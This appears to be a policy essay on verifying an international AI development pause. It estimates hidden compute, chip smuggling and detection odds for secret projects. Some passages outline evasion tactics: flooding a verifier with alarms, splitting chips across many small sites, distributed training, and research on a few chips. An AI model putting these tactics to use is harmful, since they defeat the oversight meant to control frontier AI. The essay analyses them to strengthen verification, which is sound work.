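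If doubts remained, the verifier could ask for more than the usual yes-or-no results from its automated tests, and then let people read the host's confidential declarations. The host's employees would read them first, and the verifier's staff only as a last resort. This order protects the host's secrets for as long as possible, but the verifier may at first have to trust people who work for the suspect.

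A shutdown would stop any violation on the machines it covers, but not one in a secret data center, and it could cost an innocent company a great deal. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter parties from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. Such penalties would sometimes fall on honest parties, so they would have to be mild.

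The IAEA has a comparable intermediate step. If a country's explanations are inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection that goes beyond its routine access, but it must first consult the country. Consultation can clear up a mistake before it becomes public. It also warns a cheater, so the parties to an AI agreement would need to set a short deadline for it.

### Accusing in bad faith and flooding the system

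Governments can make accusations for reasons other than enforcement. In 1997, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the accusation that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon was connected to the US Senate's debate on the test ban, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. Under an AI agreement, a government could demand inspections to steal a rival's secrets, or call for shutdowns to slow the rival down. Friedman writes that Plan A's parties would still have to trust each other, among other things, not to use inspections for spying.

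The parties could limit this abuse by giving each government a fixed number of challenge inspections a year and requiring it to show its evidence to a neutral panel. But a government might have used up its quota by the time it had a real lead, or might give up an inspection rather than expose an informant to the panel. Charging the accuser for access would discourage frivolous demands, but it could reward hosts for looking suspicious. North Korea received food worth about $300 million after it let inspectors into a tunnel that turned out to be empty, although the United States insisted that the aid was purely humanitarian.

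Public evidence also helps protect against false alarms. More than 10,000 seismographic stations operate around the world, so scientists outside government could check the American claim in 1997. Readings from an AI data center would mostly be confidential, so an innocent company would have a harder time clearing its name.

A violator could also flood the system with alarms, for example by running unusual but permitted work at many of its sites. Suppose the verifier can investigate 20 alarms a year and the violator causes 100 extra ones. There would be about 121 alarms, and the verifier could investigate only one in six. The chance that the violation both sets off an alarm and gets investigated would fall from nearly 80% to 13%. If the verifier raised its alarm threshold to reduce the workload, it would miss more violations.

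The verifier could investigate a random selection of the alarms, giving priority to those that several channels support, and make the party with the most alarms pay for extra inspectors. The parties could also limit the number of unexplained alarms for each country and require any country that exceeds the limit to simplify its operations or accept closer monitoring. An honest country with old equipment might exceed the limit too, but it would have much less reason than a cheater to refuse help in fixing the problem.

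## How much AI compute could a state hide?

The amount of compute that a state can hide depends largely on how well other governments can count its chips. A verifier adds up the chips that the state has made or imported, then subtracts those that it exported or scrapped and those that inspectors have located:

unlocated compute = made + imported − exported − scrapped − located

If the first two figures are complete, the state cannot be hiding more than the remainder. It may be hiding much less, because some of the missing chips will be broken, in storage or wrongly recorded.

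Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, gives a small example of chips going unaccounted for. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 (about 111,000 H100 equivalents) could have gone to China, though *Diversion and resale* allows for the possibility that none did.

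For a whole country, the total is usually an estimate, and any error in it carries over to the remainder. Suppose a verifier estimates a country's stock at 2.8 million H100e and inspectors locate 2.7 million, leaving a remainder of 100,000. If the true stock could be 5% larger than the estimate, the country might have another 140,000, so the upper bound on hidden compute is 240,000 H100e. To be sure that a country is hiding less than 1% of its compute, a verifier has to know the total to within 1%.

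### Two estimates of China's compute

Outsiders do not know China's total nearly that well. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up four sources of supply:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
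| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The ranges are narrower where companies publish their sales. The top of the range is about 24% above the median for legal purchases, but almost three times the median for smuggled chips, for which nobody publishes sales. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

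The range for the total was calculated by adding up the four low figures and the four high ones. All four estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once, so if their errors are independent, roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million would be closer to a real 90% range. Even that is much too wide for an agreement, because inspectors could locate 2.8 million H100e and still be unable to rule out another 1.2 million.

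About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100e are in China. The other million are in countries whose governments could help count them. According to a speech on a Chinese government website, China had 1.59 million petaFLOP per second of AI compute at the end of 2025. One petaFLOP per second is 10^15 operations a second. An H100 can do about one petaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about two in 8-bit, so the official figure could mean either 1.6 million H100e or 0.8 million. An agreement would have to settle questions like which precision to use before anyone declared their compute, because the difference between the two readings is larger than most estimates of all the chips smuggled into China.

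A verifier who counted only H100e would underrate a hidden stock of chips like Nvidia's H20 if the violator wanted to run models rather than train them. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because they do arithmetic relatively slowly. But they have a lot of fast memory, and Zakaria thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated the total from how much work China's chips do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Corvino assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip works for four months a year at 80% of capacity, training requires another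 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino also assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e.

The match is striking because the two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But Corvino's result depends mainly on the 20% figure, which comes from conversations and common opinion. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. About 271,000 H100e are running on average over the year, and dividing that by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. Corvino concedes that both articles could contain errors that cancel out.

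In principle, a verifier could look for hidden compute by comparing the two kinds of estimate, because chips in a secret project would appear in the supply but not in the known workloads. However, an error of one percentage point in the assumed share of chips in use could hide a fairly large secret project, since lowering that share from 20% to 19% adds almost 150,000 H100e to Corvino's total.

### Plan A's estimate

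Under an agreement, verifiers would have sales records and inspectors as well as press reports. In a supplement to its Plan A scenario on covert AI projects, the AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the scenario's 2029 deal. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 in the scenario, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

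The estimate assumes that China runs the diversion competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The diversion counts as successful if the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American analysts might be fairly sure that China was cheating and still lack proof. China could safely divert less if the United States were willing to act on a combination of weaker clues, and more if the United States carried out the plan badly.

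Several other figures for Plan A are in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Figure | Share of 200 million H100e | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e | 0.1% to 1.4% | What China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence (80% interval) |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | The median for a secret project, as a reader quoted it |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | What the secret project has in a branch of the story where China cheats |
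| 1 million H100e | 0.5% | Chips still missing in the main story after a satellite search |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5% | Chips that Scott Alexander's summary treats as hidden |

A member of the project's team replied to the reader that the 1.5 million did not yet account for the chance that the other side later finds the chips. The 500,000 is an assumption for one storyline. It is well inside the 80% interval, so the two numbers are compatible, although neither comment explains why the story uses a third of the median. Some of the figures may also come from different versions. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the scenario's changelog lists corrections and updates to its supplements as late as September 23, 2026.

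Hamamoto also describes how the governments in the story count the chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e (implying a world total of about 280 million by then). Investigators cannot trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because the owners had retired the chips. Analysts later find half of this missing 1% in data centers they identify from satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

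Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, writes that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so it makes sense as a rounded worst case. But Alexander also concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under audit, which does not follow, because the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 14% of the world's compute. If that share held until 2029, a secret Chinese project with 1.4% of the world's compute would have the equivalent of a tenth of China's, and one with the median of 0.75% would have about a twentieth.

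Such a project would still be small compared with the AI industry operating legally. Someone who worked on the estimate wrote in the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. But it could quickly exceed the limits in stricter proposals. Running at half their peak speed, 500,000 H100s would take just over an hour to perform 10^24 operations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit for a training run.

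### How many chips have already gone missing?

Plan A's estimate is a forecast about a deal nobody has made, but American export controls offer some evidence about how many chips smugglers can get past real rules. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and about a third of China's.

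Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from cases of diversion and once from the market where smuggled chips are resold.

To estimate diversion, the researchers listed allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine tenths of that. The researchers reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment affects the estimate most. Suppose that 200,000 H100e from the known cases reached China. The true total is 250,000 if investigators have discovered 80% of all smuggling, and 2 million if they have discovered 10%.

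No one knows the real detection rate. The researchers used a median of about 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest rates of 25% and 33%. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. The researchers argue that the rate should be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, since catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but a comparison with tax evasion is weak evidence for a number that can change the answer by a factor of eight.

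To estimate resale, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found more than 70 sellers. Many handled dozens of chips a month, and several mentioned deals involving hundreds or thousands. The estimate assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting. A typical seller might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The researchers then raised the total somewhat because they thought about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers.

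They combined all this in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats the process many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

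The combined interval is narrower because the researchers averaged a random draw from each method, so high draws from one were often offset by low draws from the other. The narrower interval is justified if the two methods err independently. But both rely heavily on reporting by a few news organizations, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. If reporters have overlooked a whole kind of smuggling, both estimates will be too low, so the wider intervals are safer to use.

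Other estimates are similar but not independent either. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria treated those 140,000 chips as H100s and added a new estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to get the 452,000 in the table of China's supply. Epoch AI's resale method also follows CNAS's model, so all three estimates rely partly on the same calculation.

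These estimates can also change quickly. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose 30% from 240,000 H100e because of a single case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of equipment.

### Are smuggled chips hidden chips?

Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, was about 1.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is slightly above the high end of Plan A's interval. At first sight, Plan A's estimate looks much too optimistic.

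However, a chip that has evaded American export controls is not necessarily hard to find. Selling such chips is legal in China, and reporters have found sellers on online marketplaces. If China joined an agreement that included an amnesty, companies that had bought smuggled chips could declare them without fear. Plan A's range covers only what is still missing after a search by both governments.

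If smuggled chips were still 3% of the world's compute in 2029, they would amount to about 6 million H100e. Investigators would need to find three quarters of them to bring the hidden amount down to Plan A's median of 1.5 million, and more than 90% to bring it down to the 500,000 in the story. Finding that many would be possible if private companies owned most of the chips and wanted an amnesty. It would be much harder if the Chinese government had acquired them for a secret project, since that government would be helping to run the search.

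If smuggling stopped, the old chips would matter less each year. The 660,000 H100e that had reached China by 2025 would be 0.3% of the stock in 2029. They would also be aging. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not repair large clusters of smuggled chips, although other engineers might.

### Advance warning

Plan A's estimate gives China one year to prepare. Warning time matters a great deal at first, but additional time matters less and less because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading designers had sold chips totaling 20 million H100e by about the end of 2025. Growing to 200 million in three years means more than doubling every year, so over half of the compute that exists when the deal begins would be less than a year old.

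Suppose that a state can divert 1% of all new AI compute, starting some time before the deal:

| Head start | New compute in that time (H100e) | Diverted (H100e) | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 35 million | 350,000 | 0.2% |
| One year | 107 million | 1.1 million | 0.5% |
| Two years | 157 million | 1.6 million | 0.8% |
| Three years | 180 million | 1.8 million | 0.9% |

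The 1% is invented, and the result is proportional to it. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that roughly 3% of the world's compute has been smuggled. At that share, a one-year head start would yield 3.2 million H100e, which is more than the top of Plan A's interval.

A government that wanted to hide compute would probably have at least a year's notice of an agreement, because negotiations between great powers are slow and hard to keep secret. The other side can use the same time to start keeping records. Zakaria recommends that the United States require cloud companies to identify their customers, which it could do without any agreement. Records from before the talks would be especially valuable, because the talks would not yet have given anyone a reason to falsify them.

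After the deal, the hidden stock should stop growing if inspectors control the supply of new chips. In the Plan A story, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034, and 1.5 million hidden H100e would be 0.0025% of that. Under a treaty that froze or reduced the legal stock, the same 1.5 million would remain a significant share of the world's compute. A member of the Plan A team made this point about a secret project with 100,000 chips. The project would gain little strategic advantage while everyone else's compute kept growing, but might gain a real one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry.

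### Chips made at home

Imported chips leave records with foreign manufacturers, shippers and customs offices, but a country that makes its own chips holds most of the records itself. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies made about half of the compute inside China, and that Huawei made more than three quarters of that. Zakaria could estimate their output fairly well from company reports, but those companies had no treaty to evade, and some wanted to impress investors before selling shares. A government planning to cheat on an agreement would want them to report less.

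If Chinese factories had produced 10 million H100e by 2029 and foreign inspectors could verify this only to within 15%, their count could be off by 1.5 million H100e, as much as Plan A's median estimate of all the compute China could hide. Inspectors stationed in the factories could count new chips far more accurately, but they would have to reconstruct earlier production from documents and from what the factories' equipment could have made.

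Zakaria writes that it is also unclear whether Chinese chips perform as well as their makers claim. If they fall short, a verifier who relied on chip counts and published specifications would overestimate the amount of hidden compute. Inspectors could settle this by testing a sample of each chip model.

China would have a similar problem with the United States. Sales records for American companies' chips are much better, but there are far more of these chips. If Americans controlled 150 million of the world's 200 million H100e, an accounting error of 1% could conceal 1.5 million H100e.

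### The quality of records

Trade data alone reveal only a small part of chip smuggling. In the study of smuggling routes described earlier, C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 750 H100e, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling.

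Manufacturers' records are much more useful, because investigators can match each sale with a machine instead of subtracting one rough estimate from another. Bloomberg, for example, compared the chips Megaspeed had imported with those Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. But the method works only as long as each owner keeps records.

Better records reduce the number of chips a state could hide and protect honest states. A country that has lost track of 2% of its chips through careless bookkeeping cannot prove that it is not hiding them, so it would have a strong interest in correcting its records before an agreement took effect.

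### Is near-complete accounting realistic?

Friedman doubts that anyone could achieve such precision in time. Plan A calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and Friedman estimates that its story goes from early prototypes to that coverage in about three years. According to the project's own review of the technology, core work on physical inspection, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring either has not begun or is behind schedule.

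Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each country has abilities that it lacks. China is good at building things and directing companies, but much less suited to truthfully disclosing military-linked activities. In the United States, private companies own the data centers and could challenge the government in court. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control important parts of the supply chain, and each would want something in return for its help. Even if everyone agreed to cooperate, they would still have to trust the first declarations, on which the rest of the accounting depends.

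Plan A's supporters can reply that most of the counting is easy. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, written for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare. The count also needs less new technology than the rest of the plan, because inspectors can count a building's chips without devices that show what the chips are computing. Delays in developing those devices therefore need not delay the count.

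This answers only part of Friedman's objection. An owner who could declare a data center may not have done so, and the integrity of reports is one of the areas where work is behind. The political delays are also hard to dismiss. After several years of American export controls, outsiders still cannot say whether smugglers have brought 300,000 H100e into China or more than a million.

If governments located 97% of the world's compute in 2029 instead of 99%, the amount missing would triple, from 2 million H100e to 6 million. Not all of it would be in one country or in working order, but a verifier could not safely assume that a secret project had only the 500,000 H100e in the Plan A story.

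## Would a hidden project stay hidden?

The secret project in the Plan A story has 500,000 H100e. That many chips might go unnoticed in storage for years, but to train models with them, a government needs buildings, cooling, spare parts, a great deal of electricity and skilled operators, and any of these can reveal the project.

### What a running project would expose

At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw about one gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. About 200,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can do the same amount of arithmetic and would draw about 450 megawatts, at a little over two kilowatts each. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest AI data centers in the world, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. A secret project in one place would therefore need 40% to 80%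 as much power as Abilene, far more than the 100 megawatts below which Epoch AI's satellite database misses many sites.

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site would need the rows of fans that analysts look for. It would also need a substation and power lines. National electricity statistics would not reveal the site, because drawing a gigawatt all year would use less than 0.1% of China's electricity. The local grid company would notice the demand, but it would probably answer to the government hiding the project.

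Buying the chips also leaves traces. The smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected show that investigators do discover at least part of the diversion on this scale, though it may take them years. Kondi attributes China's continued success in getting restricted chips partly to poor coordination between countries, which an agreement might improve.

Thousands of people might build the site without knowing its purpose, but those who run it and do the research would have to know more. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A project that recruited 300 people from a pool of 20,000 would take 1.5% of the profession, and an intelligence agency that tracked leading researchers might notice that the recruits had stopped publishing or changing jobs.

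The models a hidden project produces could also expose it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) reported that researchers had found fingerprints of the restricted chips in Chinese models. This method works only on models that outsiders can examine. A secret project could avoid detection this way by not releasing its models, but it would then earn no revenue from customers.

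### A year-by-year estimate

These signs allow a rough estimate. Suppose the government builds the site and buys most of the equipment in the first year, then runs the project from the second year on. Satellites and purchase records are most useful in the first year, while the chance that leaks or foreign intelligence reveal the project is the same every year. "Finding" the project here means that at least one channel locates it, which may not be enough to convince other governments.

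| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data, first year | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Satellites and power data, each later year | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Purchase records, first year | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Purchase records, each later year | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Leaks by insiders, every year | 1% | 6% | 39% |
| Foreign intelligence, every year | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that security defeats all four channels for good | 50% | 30% | 10% |

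Only the leak figures come from data, and the rest are guesses. The leak figures are based on 2,000 insiders and the lowest and highest rates in Grimes's leak model, with a rate between the two (about 32 in a million per year) for the central case. The last row allows for common-cause failure, and the percentages above it apply only to projects whose security is imperfect.

In the central case, the chance that all four channels miss an imperfectly protected project in the first year is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.94 × 0.90, or 58%. In each later year it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.90, or 76%. Multiplying the yearly figures gives the chance that such a project is still hidden, and 70% of projects are of this kind. The overall chance of finding the project is then:

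| Time since construction began | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 30% | 78% |
| 2 years | 9% | 39% | 86% |
| 3 years | 12% | 47% | 89% |
| 5 years | 16% | 56% | 90% |
| 10 years | 25% | 66% | 90% |

The central estimate passes 50% in the fourth year. But the low and high cases are so far apart that a government could defend almost any opinion about secret projects with assumptions that are not absurd. It would be very unlucky for every assumption to be wrong in the same direction, so it is also worth changing one at a time and leaving the others at their central values:

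| Assumption changed from low to high | Found within 1 year | Found within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | 22% to 45% | 51% to 65% |
| Purchase records | 25% to 42% | 52% to 64% |
| Leaks by insiders | 28% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| Foreign intelligence | 27% to 36% | 50% to 65% |
| Security that defeats every channel | 21% to 38% | 40% to 72% |

In the first year, satellites matter most to whether a hidden project is detected. After five years, the quality of the project's security matters about twice as much as anything else. A verifier that wants early detection should therefore spend money on watching construction sites, while one that can wait should look for a source of evidence that good security doesn't block.

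The estimate assumes one large site. A government could divide the same chips among ten sites of 45 to 100 megawatts each. Each site would be harder to recognize from above, but investigators could discover any of the ten, and finding one might lead them to the others.

### Comparison with Plan A's forecast

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to succeed. One member of the team estimated around a 10% chance that such a project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

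In the central estimate above, a project that began in 2029 would have about a one in three chance of still being hidden in 2040. That is compatible with a 10% chance of success if a project that stayed hidden had about a 30% chance of progressing fast enough. With the low assumptions, about three quarters of projects would stay hidden, and the chance of progressing fast enough would have to be about 14%. A 10% chance of success therefore does not imply a 90% chance of detection, because much of the team's confidence could come from expecting the project to be slow.

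In a branch of the scenario where China runs a secret project with the computing power of 500,000 H100 chips, the project would not match top human experts until about 2043 or reach superintelligence until about 2044, several years after the legal projects. The team thinks other governments would very likely have found it by then. If there were no such project, those governments would be "very confident" of that by 2040, partly because of lie detectors that do not exist yet. Today's polygraphs are a poor substitute. Scher notes that scientists have not established that they work for screening staff, although even an unreliable result could prompt a closer look.

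One commenter, discussing a world that had dismantled its chip industry, thought espionage had a better than 70% chance of exposing a project with 100,000 chips. This is close to the central estimate for ten years, but the commenter gave no calculation or time limit.

### Thousands of small sites

A government or company could also try to avoid having any large site by using distributed training. Each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it on a share of the data, and exchanges the resulting updates with the other sites over the internet. Developers have usually considered this impractical for large models because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data center.

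MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies this as a weakness in the institute's draft treaty. The draft forbids linking chips at different sites to get around the limit of 16 H100e, but the owner of a small site could deny that it belonged to a network. To find out how serious the problem was, MIRI built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried.

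Its solution is to limit memory as well as computing power. A site would need to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This could matter for chips like Nvidia's H20, which counts as only about 0.15 H100e but has 96 gigabytes of memory. The original rule would allow 107 H20s at an unregistered site, while the new one would allow only 13. According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and require five times as many sites.

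MIRI then argues that other governments would very probably discover the network, and gives three reasons. Investigators would locate nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a secret network. Some of the technicians who visited the tens of thousands of sites might report it. Inspectors who visited one site might find evidence that led them to the rest, though MIRI concedes that an operator could make this difficult.

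The argument about technicians is the best of the three. Spreading 500,000 H100e over sites of 16 would take 31,250 sites. If two people at each site knew what the machines were for, Grimes's lowest leak rate would give a 23% chance of a leak each year, and the highest would make one almost certain. However, MIRI claims only that no one could *guarantee* the silence of so many people, which is weaker than claiming that one of them would probably talk. Most technicians also would not need to know what the machines were for. If 1,000 people knew, the yearly chance of a leak would be between 0.4% and 22%.

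The argument about counting chips depends on how complete the count is. In the Plan A story, 1 million H100e are still missing after a satellite search, enough for two networks of this size. Inspectors who found a site with 16 H100e would have no violation to report unless they could link it to others, because such a site is legal by itself. Satellites would be almost no help, since each site would use only about 32 kilowatts.

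MIRI gives no probability of detection, and its simulator models networks that nobody has built. Its conclusion is still reasonable for a frontier-scale model, because training one would take so many sites. It is much less convincing for a violation of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. One site with 16 H100s would need about four years to reach that limit, so four sites could reach it in one year, or eight sites if slow connections wasted half their time. A few people could run eight sites, and the verifier would probably never learn of the resulting model, though it would be far behind the frontier.

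### Research on a few chips

Research to improve algorithms is even harder to detect. About half of the innovations that Scher discusses took no more than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. Eight H100s can do that much in three days, and the draft treaty would begin to monitor training runs only at ten times that amount. The experiments would break the rules because of their purpose, which power meters cannot measure. Leaks would also be unlikely, since even at Grimes's highest rate, a team of five would have only about a 0.1% chance of one each year.

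Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban on such research. Seventeen, such as automatic review of a company's code, apply only to organizations or chips the verifier already knows about. Eight are meant for covert projects, and Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective of these.

One suggestion is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Investigators could also run sting operations, in which they pretend to recruit for a secret project. This would catch people who agreed to join and make researchers suspicious of real offers. International search warrants could turn up notes and code, because researchers find it hard to work without keeping records. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent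 for such searches by letting countries request an inspection of any site at short notice, but no country has ever done so.

A ban would also discourage people from doing the research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level once the research became a crime, but calls this figure speculative. Even if the figure is right, the remaining researchers would include the people most willing to break the law, and perhaps some who worked for governments that protected them.

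The best opportunity to catch a hidden project may come when its researchers need more chips to test their ideas at large scale. If they used a monitored data center, reviewers could check their training code for unpublished methods. This would keep secret discoveries off most of the world's compute, but the researchers could still use them in a secret data center. Small experiments and a large hidden stock of chips are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

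Automation could make a secret project harder to find. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers. If the number of insiders in the central estimate fell from 2,000 to 200, the chance of finding the project within five years would fall only from 56% to 52%, because leaks add little to that chance. But the true drop would be larger, since foreign intelligence agencies would also have fewer people to recruit.

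### How fast could a small project progress?

Some hidden projects will probably never be discovered, however long the verifier waits. The other parties are then protected only if the project is too small to achieve anything important in time.

The best guess in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is that rapid AI progress driven by AI research would take about six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio holds for each further factor of ten, a project with 1/*r* of a company's compute would take 6^(log₁₀ *r*) times as long as the company to do the same research.

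If the project with 500,000 H100e has a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal, as another member of the team estimated, the company had about 15 million. The formula then gives these results:

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Years needed to do what the company could do in one year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 49 | 15 to 92 |
| 500,000 | 14 | 6 to 22 |
| 1.5 million | 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
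| 2.8 million | 4 | 2.5 to 5 |

In the scenario, the pause takes effect in 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. One reader asked why a secret project would need more than a decade to do that last year of work. The table's rough figure is fourteen years, which counted from 2030 gives 2044, the date in the story. The team's model is more detailed, though, and the exact match may be luck.

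The table also shows why the number of missing chips matters. If China hid 2.8 million H100e, the top of Plan A's range, the project would need about four years. At the central detection rates, it would have nearly a 50% chance of finishing before anyone found it, though a project that large would leave more traces than those rates are based on.

These times hold only if the project's algorithms are no better than the company's were. Critics doubt this, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research. If published methods became ten times as efficient, the 500,000 H100e could do what 5 million did before, and the 14 years would shrink to a little over two. Plan A concedes that a new approach to AI would immediately reach any secret projects, so it calls for most progress to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Scher cites evidence that supports Plan A,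 since several of the most important past innovations work better at large scale, and a small project would therefore gain less from them than the companies that published them.

A software breakthrough could invalidate this calculation. One reader argued that a human brain does the equivalent of about one petaFLOP per second, roughly what one H100 can do. By that measure, the secret project would have enough hardware for half a million brains and would lack only the right software. A member of the team replied that people have long tried and failed to design AI that works like a brain, and that sudden leaps of this kind are rare. That is a fair reason to think a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but it is less reassuring over a decade, especially if AI systems as capable as top scientists are working on the problem.

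The project might also skip much of the work by stealing a finished model, or by training its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Larsen lists both among the questions that need more research. In the scenario, governments become confident before training resumes in 2030 that they can prevent theft, and Larsen writes that they could otherwise extend the pause. But the secret project would already have any model it had stolen before the deal.

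How much progress a hidden project needs depends on what everyone else is doing. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal projects, but under a complete halt it would not have to. A member of the Plan A team imagined such a halt lasting until 2040 while negotiators argued about how to restart. By then, a secret project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and might be only a few years from automating AI research.

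## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Under the central estimate above, other governments would have a little less than a 50% chance of finding a large secret project within three years. Whether that risk would deter a government from cheating depends on what it could gain if it weren't caught and what it would lose if it were.

### The basic condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay by the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. In Becker's analysis, people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time. Those who do so have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

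A government can make the same calculation about a treaty. Let G be its gain from a violation that goes unpunished and L its loss from one that others punish, both compared with complying. If q is the chance of being caught and punished, the expected result of cheating is (1 − q) × G − q × L. Compliance pays when this is negative, which means that

q > G / (G + L)

Suppose a cheater gains 100 by succeeding and loses 50 if caught and punished. The chance of being caught and punished must then exceed 67% to deter cheating. If the loss is 400, the chance only has to exceed 20%.

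Other governments might also discover a violation and do nothing, in which case the cheater keeps its gain. If p is the detection probability and r is the chance that a detected violation is answered, then q is p × r, and the detection probability has to exceed G / (r × (G + L)):

| Loss if punished (gain = 100) | Every detection answered | Three in four answered | Half answered |
|---|---|---|---|
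| 50 | 67% | 89% | No probability is enough |
| 100 | 50% | 67% | No probability is enough |
| 400 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 900 | 10% | 13% | 20% |

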